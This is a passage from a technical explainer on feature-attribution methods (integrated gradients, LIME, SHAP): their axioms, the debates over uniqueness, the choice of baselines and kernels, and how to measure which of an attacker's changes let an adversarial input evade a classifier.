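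**Symmetry** requires two features that are interchangeable in the formula to receive equal contributions if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. In the toy classifier, this rules out adding x1 before x2, because that order credits their product only to x2.

Lerma and Lucas use a picture of a product of two features that also explains the role of the straight line. The picture has x1 on the horizontal axis, x2 on the vertical axis, and a path from the baseline to the input. The area under the path is the contribution of x1, and the area above it is that of x2. For the toy classifier, the square has an area of 4. If x1 is added first, the path runs along the bottom edge and then up the right-hand side, so there is no area under it. The straight diagonal cuts the square in half and gives each feature 2 points.

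### A rule from cost sharing

Economists had studied the same formula for decades under a different name. Suppose several towns share a water system whose cost depends on how much water each town demands. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a theory that yields a rule for dividing such costs. Under this rule, all demands grow from zero in fixed proportion, and each town pays the extra cost that its own water adds along the way. Sarpong and Commey show that this rule becomes integrated gradients if we replace the cost with the classifier's score, the demands with features, and zero demand with the baseline.

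The ordinary Shapley value instead adds each feature in one jump. The two rules agree for the toy classifier, but not for every classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the score min(x1, x2), the smaller of two features, at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). The straight line between them consists of the points (α, 3α), where x1 is always the smaller feature, so the gradient is (1, 0) throughout. Integrated gradients therefore gives contributions of (1, 0).

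For the Shapley value, adding x1 first leaves the score at min(1, 0) = 0, and adding x2 then raises it to 1, so x2 gets the whole point. In the opposite order, x1 gets it, so each feature averages one half. Integrated gradients credits x1 because it limits the score, while the Shapley value credits both features because the score is 0 if either is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective which result to prefer.

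There are two practical arguments for preferring integrated gradients to the Shapley value. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so adding them one at a time in a single order requires 10,000 calls to the network, and there are so many possible orders that one can only sample a few. The Shapley value also uses mixtures of the input and the baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data. This second argument is weaker, because the straight line that integrated gradients follows can also pass through images unlike the training data.

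### The dispute over uniqueness

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second part of sensitivity. A path method integrates gradients along a path, not necessarily a straight one, from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients uses the straight line, and they claimed that only this path also satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged an exception for methods that average over several paths, such as the Shapley value.

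Both steps are wrong as stated. Lerma and Lucas disproved the second with a path that is straight when two features start at equal values and end at equal values, and curved otherwise. The symmetry axiom doesn't constrain the cases where the path is curved, so a method that uses this path satisfies the axiom without being integrated gradients. They admit the path is artificial and see no reason to use it in practice.

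Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found the problem with the first step. Sundararajan and colleagues had relied on a cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that higher demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for classifiers, since a feature can lower a score.

Their counterexample uses the score x1·x2, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0), rather than straight to the input. The score stays at 0 on the first leg, rises to 1 on the second as x1 grows, and falls back to 0 on the third as x2 shrinks. The contributions are therefore 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, even though x2 is 0 in both the baseline and the input. This method satisfies all four axioms but falls outside the theorem, which covers only paths on which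 no feature reverses direction, and averages of such paths.

Lundstrom and colleagues excluded such detours by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which states that if the score never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input, no feature may receive a negative contribution. With this axiom, they proved a corrected version of the first step, in which the qualifying methods are exactly the averages over paths that never turn back. The Shapley value is also one of these methods, so singling out integrated gradients requires further conditions.

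Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies:

| Distinctive condition | Conditions that go with it |
|---|---|
| Scale invariance: changing a feature's units does not change its contribution | Symmetry; the method uses a single path without turning back |
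| Proportionality: if the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, contributions are proportional to the features' values | Linearity, completeness, scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity |
| Symmetric monotonicity: if one feature's gradient is everywhere at least as large as another's, so is its contribution per unit of change, even when the two belong to different models | Linearity, completeness, no credit for unused features; for networks with ReLUs, also non-decreasing positivity |
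| Products of powers: credit for a product is divided in proportion to the exponents | The model is smooth, and attributions for its polynomial approximations approach the attribution for the model itself |

The first set is the closest to the original argument. If a model takes temperature in Fahrenheit and someone adapts it to Celsius, scale invariance requires the contributions to stay the same, so every path must be a stretched copy of the path from all zeros to all ones. On that path, all features start equal and end equal, so symmetry applies and forces the path to be straight. This closes the loophole that Lerma and Lucas found.

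Whether these conditions are desirable is debatable. With a baseline of zero, the score x1¹⁰⁰·x2 at the input (2, 2) is 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value divides this score equally between the two features, while integrated gradients gives x1 a share of 100/101. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the unequal split fairer because x1 appears 100 times in the product. But setting either feature to zero would remove the entire score, so an analyst who wants to know the effect of deleting features might reasonably prefer the equal split. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also concede that proportionality makes more sense for dividing the returns on an investment than for explaining a classifier, and they consider it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists.

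### What the axioms leave open

The min example shows how a method can satisfy every axiom in the original list and still mislead someone investigating an attack. Suppose a filter flags an input when min(x1, x2) is at least 1, and the input is (1, 3). Setting x2 to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0 and lets the input pass. But integrated gradients gives x2 a contribution of zero, so an analyst might conclude that tampering with x2 is harmless. The sensitivity axiom does not prevent this, because it only covers inputs that differ from the baseline in a single feature.

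The attribution can also change abruptly when the input barely changes. At (2.9, 3), the same calculation attributes the whole score to x1, with contributions of (2.9, 0). At (3.1, 3), x2 is the smaller feature and the contributions are (0, 3), although the score has changed by only 0.1. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such jumps are possible in networks with ReLU or max functions, but that if the gradient's rate of change is bounded, the attribution's is too. An analyst who compares the attributions of an original and an attacked input may therefore see a large difference even when the scores hardly differ.

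Uniqueness proofs also take some of the most important choices as given. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that a set of axioms completely determines the contributions once the path is fixed, but the path must still be chosen. The path starts at the baseline, and none of the axioms above selects a baseline. Sarpong and Commey therefore argue that the uniqueness results strengthen the case for integrated gradients but do not free it from assumptions. A theorem discussed in a later section also shows that complete and linear methods can fail to answer some basic questions about a model's behaviour.

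Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, objected that any list of axioms may be incomplete and tested attributions by experiment instead. They replaced up to 30 highly rated regions in each of 1,000 photographs with random pixels and measured how far the scores of two image networks fell. Their method, which averages over noisy copies of the input and satisfies completeness only loosely, found influential regions better than integrated gradients and produced less noisy maps. Sundararajan and colleagues' earlier objection applies to this test, because patches of random pixels are unlike the photographs used in training. Still, the test measures whether changing the highly rated parts of an image changes the decision, which completeness does not guarantee.

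The axioms are more useful for ruling out the attribution method as a source of error. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to another network for molecules, several atoms in the same molecule received identical contributions, even though they were bonded to different atoms. Because the method depends only on the function the network computes, this suggested a problem in the network. They then examined its design and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As a result, it treated atoms alike if they were of the same type and had the same number of bonds of each kind.

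## Choosing the neighbourhood, the baseline and the score

The axioms for integrated gradients do not determine which baseline to use, and LIME has several settings that no axiom covers. Changing the baseline or a setting can greatly change an attribution, and even reverse its signs, for the same classifier and input. Analysts should therefore choose them to fit the question they are asking.

### Kernel width

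The kernel width determines how quickly LIME discounts copies that have lost more parts. For the toy classifier, f = x1·x2 + x3 at the input (2, 2, 1), equal weights for all eight combinations gave an explanation of (2, 2, 1). Suppose instead that each missing feature multiplies a copy's weight by a factor r, as LIME's kernel for tables does. A narrower kernel means a smaller r. The exact least-squares solution is then 4/(1 + r) for x1 and x2, and 1 for x3:

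| r | x1 | x2 | x3 | Surrogate's prediction for the full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very wide kernel) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1 | 4.56 |
| 0.1 | 3.64 | 3.64 | 1 | 4.97 |
| Close to 0 (very narrow kernel) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

With a very narrow kernel, only the full input and the three copies that lack one feature matter to the fit. Each weight becomes the drop in the score when that feature alone is set to zero, which is 4 for x1, 4 for x2 and 1 for x3. These weights correctly predict the score when any one feature is removed, but not when x1 and x2 are removed together. In that case the surrogate predicts 5 − 8 = −3, while the true score is 1. A narrow kernel therefore suits an analyst who wants to know which single change would reverse a decision, while a wide kernel describes a feature's average effect when other features may be missing too.

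Very narrow kernels can fail because the software's ridge penalty pulls all feature weights towards zero. In experiments with that penalty, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* found that the feature weights vanished as the kernel narrowed. Under the formula for images, with 100 patches and a width of 0.05 instead of the default 0.25, a copy that lacks 40 patches gets a weight of about 0.00004. A thousand such copies together have much less influence than the penalty. If every feature weight is close to zero, the kernel may be too narrow, so the analyst should not conclude that no feature matters.

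At intermediate widths, changing the width can reverse the sign of a feature's weight. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the weight of the word "came" in one document was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default for text unsatisfactory in many respects. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* found similar reversals for a model of wine data. However, it recommends large widths and considers the default for tables, which grows with the number of columns, satisfactory. An analyst can repeat the explanation at several widths and distrust the weight of any feature whose sign changes.

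### What theory predicts for linear models

A linear classifier is a useful test because its correct explanation is known. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the weights that LIME approaches for such a classifier as the number of copies grows. They studied a slightly simplified version for tables, which measures distance between the rows themselves instead of between their lists of ones and zeros. The weight of feature j is

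weight_j = a_j · k_j

Here a_j is the feature's coefficient in the classifier, which is also the classifier's gradient with respect to that feature. The factor k_j depends on the input, the bins, the spread of the data and the kernel width, but not on the classifier. A feature the classifier ignores has a coefficient of zero, so LIME gives it no weight apart from sampling noise.

LIME's weights are proportional to the gradient, but each feature has its own factor, so the sizes of two weights are not directly comparable. Garreau and von Luxburg used the classifier f = 10x1 − 10x2 with eight further features that had no effect. At a width of 1, the weights were about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2, although the score is equally steep in both. At a width of 0.53, the factor for x2 was zero, so x2 disappeared from the explanation while x1 kept a nonzero weight. They also proved that the surrogate's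 prediction for the input generally differs from the classifier's score, even with unlimited perturbed copies of the input.

The released software behaves better in this respect. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that with the software's default distance, the width does not affect the weights LIME assigns when it explains a linear classifier. The number of bins does affect them, and a poor choice can remove a feature from the explanation.

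### Cutting up the input

For tabular data, the weight of a linear feature equals its coefficient multiplied by the average value in the input's bin minus the mean of the other bins' averages. Suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input has the value 1. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the input falls into the third bin. The mean of the other three averages is −0.83, so the coefficient is multiplied by 3.33. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the input falls into the middle bin. The mean of the other four averages is also 0, so the weight is zero whatever the coefficient.

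*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* confirmed this by experiment. For a linear model with ten features, switching from four bins to five brought all ten weights close to zero. An analyst can detect the problem by changing the number of bins, but not by rerunning LIME with the same bins, because each run returns nearly the same wrong result.

For images, the choice of patches has a similar influence. With the shape detector that Garreau and Mardaoui studied, a patch's weight halves when the shape extends even slightly into a second patch. An analyst who suspects a sticker or another local change should therefore check that the patch boundaries follow its outline. Larger patches leave LIME with fewer weights to estimate, but they can combine relevant and irrelevant pixels.

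### Number of copies and variation between runs

For the toy classifier with equally weighted random copies, the standard deviation of each LIME weight between runs is about 2/√n, where n is the number of copies. This is about 0.2 with 100 copies and 0.03 with 5,000. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many copies, in line with the bound Garreau and von Luxburg proved.

In this example, the weights vary only because the surrogate doesn't fit the classifier exactly. If the toy classifier had no product term, any sufficiently varied set of copies would give the same weights. Unstable weights can therefore indicate that features interact. The order of the features can be unstable even when the weights are stable. Since x1 and x2 both have a true weight of 2, LIME ranks one above the other by chance, however many copies it uses.

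*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* usually repeats each explanation 100 times and plots the range of every weight, because the ranking of features varies between runs. It advises users to generate as many perturbed copies of the input as they can. Averaging over repeated runs has much the same effect, and the spread shows which differences between features are larger than the noise. Fixing the random seed makes a result reproducible, but it hides the variation without reducing it.

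Narrow kernels need more copies, since few of the random copies are close enough to the original to get much weight. Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee for text is very pessimistic. It requires a number of copies that grows with e^(10/ν²), where ν is the width, and this factor alone is about 10⁶⁹ at the default width. In their experiments with simple models and documents of about 30 distinct words, 100 runs with the default 5,000 copies agreed closely with the theoretical weights.

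### What replaces a removed part

LIME measures a part's effect relative to whatever replaces it. For a linear image classifier, Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the weight of a patch is

weight of patch = Σ λ_u · (x_u − r_u)

The sum runs over the pixels u in the patch, where λ_u is the classifier's coefficient for pixel u, x_u is the pixel's value and r_u is its replacement. A patch that equals its replacement therefore gets a weight of zero. In one experiment, the classifier had its largest coefficients in the lower right corner of an image of a handwritten digit. Both the corner and its replacement were black, so LIME gave the corner no weight.

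A black fill hides the effect of black patches, just as the default fill hides the effect of uniform ones. Comparing two fills shows whether a low weight depends on the replacement. In the toy classifier, if all copies are weighted equally, setting a missing feature to 1 instead of 0 changes LIME's explanation from (2, 2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5, 0). The third weight drops to 0 because x3 is already 1, so "removing" it changes nothing.

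### Baselines for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients gives the same answer with a baseline of b = (1, 1, 1). The points on the line from b to the input (2, 2, 1) are (1 + α, 1 + α, 1), and the gradient at each point is also (1 + α, 1 + α, 1). The average gradient is (1.5, 1.5, 1), and the input differs from b by (1, 1, 0), so the contributions are (1.5, 1.5, 0). They add up to 3, which is the input's score of 5 minus the baseline's score of 2.

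The classifier still uses x3, but the method multiplies each average gradient by x_i − b_i, which is zero for x3. With a black baseline, black pixels likewise get no credit, even if a classifier recognises a road sign by its black lettering. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects each choice of baseline with an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. *GANMEX*, a paper on comparing one class with another, notes that research on baselines is limited and that they are typically chosen as an afterthought.

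Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the contributions account for almost all of the input's score. They used black images for object recognition and for photographs of the retina. Random noise can also represent the absence of objects, but they found that black may give cleaner maps of edges. With noise, the distance x_i − b_i varies at random from pixel to pixel, and so do the contributions. Averaging over many noise images reduces this effect.

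A blurred copy of the input, used as the baseline, keeps broad areas of colour but removes fine detail. The attribution therefore concentrates on edges and textures and gives almost no credit to large areas of even colour. This helps show which details matter, but it would hide a classifier's reliance on a blue sky. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a related method that gradually blurs the image instead of darkening it, which reduces artefacts along the path.

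Another option is to average over several baselines from the training data, as Expected Gradients does, so that no single colour is invisible. In the toy classifier, averaging the results for (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) gives (1.75, 1.75, 0.5), so x3 reappears. The contributions now add up to the difference between the input's score and the average score of the baselines, which is 5 − 1 = 4. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that Expected Gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

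For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing the numbers that represent each word with zeros. No real word is represented by all zeros, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so all zeros is the natural limit of unimportance.

### Adversarial examples as baselines

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that a baseline should contain no signal at all, as well as score near zero. They warned that adversarial methods can slightly perturb a picture of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant". If an analyst uses this picture as the baseline to explain an "elephant" classification, the attribution can contain artefacts of the baseline.

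Several later methods use adversarial examples on purpose. Boundary-based integrated gradients, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes it, finds the closest input that the classifier assigns to another class and uses it as the baseline. In *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, Pan, Li and Zhu (2021) objected that integrated gradients needs a baseline. Their method moves the input in small steps towards a chosen wrong class and adds up each feature's gradient along the way. It stops when the classifier picks that class or after a maximum number of steps. The path is usually curved because the gradient changes direction.

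In *AttEXplore*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticised this procedure because a path towards one chosen class may first pass through several others. At each step, their method instead averages the gradients over several copies of the image with added noise and randomly altered fine and coarse detail. They aim for a path towards adversarial examples that would also fool other models, so that the path depends less on the peculiarities of one decision boundary.

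The case for using adversarial examples as baselines is that they depend on the model, whereas a black image is an arbitrary choice. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, argue that if the baseline always changes the decision, attribution becomes a search for the features that change it. On five image networks, their extension of AttEXplore scored on average 32.62% better than other leading methods in tests that add or remove highly rated pixels. These tests may favour such methods, which look for pixels that easily change the decision, because the tests reward finding those pixels. The paper also cautions that adversarial gradient integration may focus too much on small perturbations and neglect important features of normal inputs.

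The 2017 warning and the later methods are compatible because they address different questions. A black baseline helps to explain why the classifier detects an elephant rather than nothing, while an adversarial baseline helps to explain what separates this elephant from a nearby input that the classifier labels differently. In the toy classifier, which flags scores of at least 4, the input (1.7, 1.7, 1) scores 3.89 and is not flagged. With this input as the baseline, the contributions for (2, 2, 1) are (0.555, 0.555, 0). These correctly describe the change that crosses the threshold, but they would explain the whole score poorly because x3 gets no contribution even though it adds a full point.

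An analyst who uses an adversarial example as the baseline still has to choose an attack, because different attacks produce different adversarial examples. If the analyst already has an attacked input, they can avoid this choice by using the original input as the baseline, as the next section explains.

### Probability, logit or margin

An attribution also depends on which output it explains. Suppose an attacker makes three changes, A, B and C, to an input whose margin (the wrong class's logit minus the true class's) is −6. In this invented example, their effects on the logits simply add up:

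| Change | Wrong class's logit | True class's logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| C | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Total | +6 | −1 | +7 |

The margin rises to 1, so the attack succeeds. An attribution of the wrong class's logit gives A and C equal credit, although A raised both logits and brought the classifier no closer to the error. It gives B no credit, although B contributed most to the attack. The margin excludes shared increases like A's and includes reductions in the true class's logit. An attribution of the true class's logit alone would give C no credit.

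Probabilities also don't depend on A, but they change slowly when the classifier is confident and quickly when two classes are close. If there are only two classes, the wrong class's probability is 0.002 before the attack and 0.73 after it. Adding B first raises the probability by only 0.12, and adding C then raises it by 0.61. In the opposite order, C adds 0.04 and B adds 0.68. The two changes act independently on the margin, but converting the margin to probabilities makes them interact. Undoing only B after the attack lowers the probability by 0.68, and undoing only C lowers it by 0.61, so the two drops add up to more than the full 0.73.

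The same flattening can make gradients uninformative. Garreau and Mardaoui show that the gradient of an image network's probability can fall almost to zero where the network is very confident. An analyst studying a failed or partial attack on a confident classifier may therefore see almost no change in the probability, even if the attack has moved the margin most of the way to zero.

Someone who can only query a model often receives probabilities instead of logits. They can still compute the margin, which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the wrong class's probability to the true class's. LIME can explain this number like any other score, unless the service rounds one of the probabilities to zero. With more than two classes, the wrong class should normally be the one the classifier chose for the attacked input, and should stay the same for all copies.

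As with integrated gradients, an analyst can get LIME's weights for the margin by subtracting one logit's weights from the other's, provided both explanations use the same copies and keep the same parts. This follows from a linearity result that Garreau and Mardaoui proved for images. Unlike a probability, a margin has no natural near-zero value that represents an absence of evidence. A black image may well have a margin of −2, in which case the contributions explain the difference from −2. The baseline's margin therefore belongs in the report.

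Probabilities remain useful for other purposes. For example, if a filter blocks messages above a probability of 0.9, its operator may want to know how far each feature moved a message's probability.

### When LIME and integrated gradients agree

LIME and integrated gradients gave the same results on the toy classifier, both with a baseline of zeros and with a baseline of ones. Garreau and Mardaoui explain when to expect this agreement. For a linear classifier, a patch's LIME weight equals the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients if the replacement image serves as the baseline and LIME uses enough copies to remove the sampling noise.

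For a non-linear classifier, they approximate the score between the replacement and the input with a linear function, whose coefficients are the average gradients along the straight line. Applying the linear result to this function gives

LIME weight of patch ≈ Σ IG_u

where the sum runs over the pixels u in the patch. The approximation assumes a sufficiently smooth classifier and neglects the ridge penalty and any selection of parts.

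They tested it on 1,000 images for each of seven networks. For each image, they compared the five patches that each method rated highest and divided the number in both lists by the number in either. This score averaged 0.99 for a simple network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. For three large networks trained on photographs, it averaged between 0.35 and 0.43, so the methods typically shared two or three of their top five patches. Two random sets of five patches would score about 0.05. The weights that the methods gave to patches also often differed considerably. Some of the disagreement may come from using only 20 steps to approximate the integral.

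LIME and integrated gradients can disagree even when the score is smooth. For the score x1²·x2 at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives (2/3, 1/3), because x1 is squared. LIME with a wide kernel gives (1/2, 1/2), because it only tests the effect of removing features, and removing either one makes the score zero. The relation between the two methods fails completely for a random forest, whose score changes in steps and is flat between them. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients assigns zero to every feature, while LIME still returns useful weights.

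If the classifier is nearly linear between the baseline and the input, LIME and Integrated Gradients must agree, so their agreement adds little evidence that the baseline was a good choice. If they disagree when using the same baseline, score and patches, and neither more copies for LIME nor more steps for Integrated Gradients helps, the likely cause is an interaction between features. The analyst can then test those features by changing them together in the input and running the classifier again.

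## Measuring which of an attacker's changes moved the score

Suppose an attacker changes the input of the toy classifier, f = x1·x2 + x3, from x = (2, 2, 1) to x_adv = (1, 2, 1.5). The score falls from 5 to 3.5, which is below the threshold of 4, so the classifier no longer flags the input. The attacker lowered x1, raised x3 and left x2 unchanged, so an analyst who wants to know which change caused the evasion has to divide the drop of 1.5 between x1 and x3. Measuring the changes from the original input, or undoing them one at a time, divides the drop correctly, but subtracting one ordinary attribution from another does not.

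### Subtracting two attributions

With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives (2, 2, 1) for the original input and (1, 1, 1.5) for the attacked one. The difference, (−1, −1, +0.5), adds up to the true change in the score, −1.5, but it attributes as much of the change to x2 as to x1, although the attack did not change x2.

The error comes from the product x1·x2, which falls from 4 to 2. Each attribution splits the product equally between x1 and x2, so each feature loses 1 point. The −1 for x2 is accurate in one sense, because x2 now multiplies a smaller number and so contributes less relative to zero. But an analyst who reads it as the effect of tampering with x2 will investigate a feature that the attacker didn't change. LIME with equal weights for all combinations gives the same two attributions, so it produces the same misleading difference.

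In *Delta-XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) study this problem in models that monitor a stream of measurements. In their example, a patient's estimated risk of sepsis rises from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%. A standard explanation of the last estimate lists why the risk is still high, but the doctor wants to know why it fell. They argue that subtracting attributions does not generally explain such a change, although they prove that the differences add up to the change in the prediction if the method is linear and complete and uses a fixed baseline, as integrated gradients can. The toy example meets these conditions, so a correct total does not guarantee that the method has identified the right features.

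For images, the two attributions often explain different scores as well. *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) shows a photograph that a network classified as an African elephant with 99.00% confidence, and an attacked version that it classified as a ping-pong ball with 99.21%. Explaining each prediction gives evidence for an elephant in the first and for a ping-pong ball in the second, so subtracting one attribution from the other mixes the two classes. The paper compares the overall size of the attributions, which tended to be larger for clean images. It proposes using this difference to detect attacks, which can be done without knowing which pixel changes mattered.

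In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about two versions of a language model. They call for explaining the change itself, with placebo controls to show that a difference comes from the intervention and not from general drift. For an attack, a comparable control would be a random perturbation of the same size.

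### Using the original input as the baseline

Integrated gradients can explain the change directly with the original input as the baseline. The straight line from x to x_adv consists of the points (2 − α, 2, 1 + 0.5α), where the gradient is (2, 2 − α, 1). The average gradient is (2, 1.5, 1). Multiplying it by the changes (−1, 0, +0.5) gives contributions of (−2, 0, +0.5), which add up to the true change of −1.5.

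| Procedure | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of x, baseline of zeros | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Attribution of x_adv, baseline of zeros | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Difference between the two | −1 | −1 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Integrated gradients from x to x_adv | −2 | 0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

Lowering x1 took 2 points off the score and raising x3 added half a point, so the attack succeeded despite the change to x3. The contribution of x2 is zero because x2 did not change, but its value still affected how much lowering x1 reduced the score. If x2 had been 0.5 in both inputs, lowering x1 by 1 would have taken off only half a point.

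The warning by Sundararajan and colleagues against adversarial baselines does not apply here, because the analyst wants to see how two specific inputs differ. Swapping the baseline and the input only flips the signs of the attributions. Going from x_adv to x follows the same line backwards and gives (2, 0, −0.5).

Small perturbations also help because every image between an original and its attacked version looks almost like both, while a line from a black image to a photograph passes through dark images that the network may never have seen in training. Kim and colleagues replaced the baseline of zeros with the patient's preceding measurements for a similar reason. In their tests, this version of integrated gradients explained changes in predictions better than the existing methods they adapted.

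LIME can make the same comparison if each part that it switches off returns to its original value instead of turning grey or zero. Only the changed parts need switching, which leaves four combinations of x1 and x3 in the toy example. Because x2 stays at 2, the score is linear in the other two features, so the surrogate fits exactly, with weights of −2 and +0.5. SHAP compares an input with a set of background examples, and *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing that set to fit the question. Someone analysing an attack can use the original input as the only background example.

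These measurements require the original input. Researchers have it because their attacks start from it, but the operator of a spam filter usually sees only the attacked message. The operator can use an earlier version of the same message instead, and the contributions then explain the difference in score between the two versions.

### Restoring one change at a time

The simplest check is to restore one changed feature at a time and rerun the classifier, which requires no attribution method. Restoring x1 gives (2, 2, 1.5), which scores 5.5, so the classifier flags the input again. Restoring x3 gives (1, 2, 1), which scores 3 and still passes. The change to x1 therefore caused the evasion, which agrees with the contributions measured from the original input.

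Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, applied this test to images. They divided each attacked image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, removed the perturbation from one square at a time, and recorded how far the true class's logit rose and how far the logit of the attacker's target class fell. The sum of these two changes is the square's effect on the margin, and their ratio shows whether the perturbation there mainly suppressed the true class or promoted the target class. In an attack that made a network classify a badger as a computer, most of the perturbation worked by promoting "computer".

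Xu and colleagues also compared these effects with the size of the perturbation in each square, using 5,000 attacked images, four attack methods and two networks. Size and effect were less strongly correlated for the method that changes every pixel than for the three that concentrate their changes. Size is therefore a poorer guide to which changes mattered when an attacker spreads them over the whole image. Xu and colleagues replaced negative effects with a small positive number, which weakens the measure because a change that hindered the attack, like the one to x3, would look merely unimportant.

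### Explaining only the attacked input

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, tried to judge an attacker's changes from an explanation of the attacked input alone. They reasoned that if the changes caused the error, the changed features should count against the true class in that explanation. They tested this on eight models and three datasets:

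- CuckooTrace, their own collection of 40,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious. Its 1,549 yes-or-no features record what a program did when it ran, such as which system functions it called.
- EMBER, a public collection of Windows programs with 2,351 features that software can extract without running the program, such as information from file headers.
- MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits.

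Their attacks on the malware models only added things. In CuckooTrace they changed zeros to ones, and in EMBER they kept each feature within its permitted range. They altered lists of features without building working programs. For the digits, they added random noise to the black background and left the white strokes unchanged. They then explained the attacked programs with LIME and the attacked digits with SHAP.

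For each attacked input, they calculated two measures from the signs of the changed features' weights:

precision = ½ · (average share of changes that count for a wrong class + share of changes that count against the true class)

error = share of changes that count for the true class

The average in the first formula runs over all the wrong classes. With only two classes, both terms are the same, so precision is the share of changes that count against "malicious". Changes with a weight of zero count neither as successes nor as errors. Amich and Eshete call an attacked input highly correlated with its changes if its precision exceeds 0.5.

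| Dataset and model | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Highly correlated inputs | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace, neural network | 96% | 6% | 35% | 33% |
| CuckooTrace, logistic regression | 95% | 22% | 35% | 39% |
| CuckooTrace, random forest | 96% | 19% | 36% | 61% |
| CuckooTrace, decision tree | 96% | 8% | 67% | 38% |
| CuckooTrace, extra trees | 96% | 16% | 33% | 55% |
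| EMBER, boosted trees | 97% | 56% | 95% | 7% |
| EMBER, neural network | 93% | 12% | 97% | 5% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99% | 33% | 44% | 49% |

Averaged over the eight models, 55% of attacked inputs were highly correlated with their changes, and 36% of changes pointed the wrong way, towards the true class. The first figure varied widely between models, with both EMBER models above 90% and four of the five CuckooTrace models below 40%. Most changes to the random forest's inputs seemed to help the defender, yet the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 19%. Amich and Eshete conclude that an attack's success rate is weak evidence of whether its individual changes worked.

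The toy classifier shows how this measure can fail. With a baseline of zeros, the attribution of the attacked input is (1, 1, 1.5), so every feature counts toward flagging it. The attacker changed x1 and x3, and the measure treats both changes as errors. The error is 100% and the precision is zero, although restoring x1 alone makes the classifier flag the input again. The weight of x1 is positive because a value of 1 supports flagging the input more than the baseline value of 0 does. The attacker lowered x1 from 2 to 1, but the weight doesn't depend on the original value.

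A feature's weight can equal the effect of changing it only if its old value is the value that the explainer treats as absent. The three datasets differ in this respect:

- **CuckooTrace** meets the condition. The attack turned zeros into ones, and Amich and Eshete describe LIME as setting features to zero.
- **EMBER** often does not. If an attacker enlarges a file, for example, its old size was not zero, so the weight compares the new size with the wrong value.
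- **MNIST** meets it only in part. The changed pixels were originally black, which is zero. Amich and Eshete say that SHAP also sets features to zero, but according to *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), SHAP simulates a missing feature with values from a background dataset. If that dataset consists of other digits, the condition holds near the edges, where almost all digits are black, but not in the middle, where many have strokes.

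The best results therefore come from the dataset where the measure is hardest to interpret. Amich and Eshete suggest that EMBER's features are more sensitive to individual changes than CuckooTrace's, but the difference in results may be partly due to what LIME compared.

The CuckooTrace results are more informative, but even when the condition is met, a weight may not equal the effect of a change. LIME averages a feature's effect over copies that also lack many of the original program's other features, whereas the attacker changed a program that still had them. The measure also uses only the signs of the weights, and with 1,549 features, many weights are probably so close to zero that sampling noise can decide their sign. For the logistic regression, comparing the signs of LIME's weights with those of the model's coefficients would show how often this happened.

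Another problem is that the formula counts every change equally. Even with the correct contributions of −2 for x1 and +0.5 for x3, the toy attack would have a precision and an error of 50% each, although the helpful change moved the score four times as far as the harmful one. The formula is even stricter with ten classes. If every change lowered the true digit's score and raised the score of only one wrong digit, the precision would be ½ · (1/9 + 1), or about 0.56, barely above the threshold for a high correlation.

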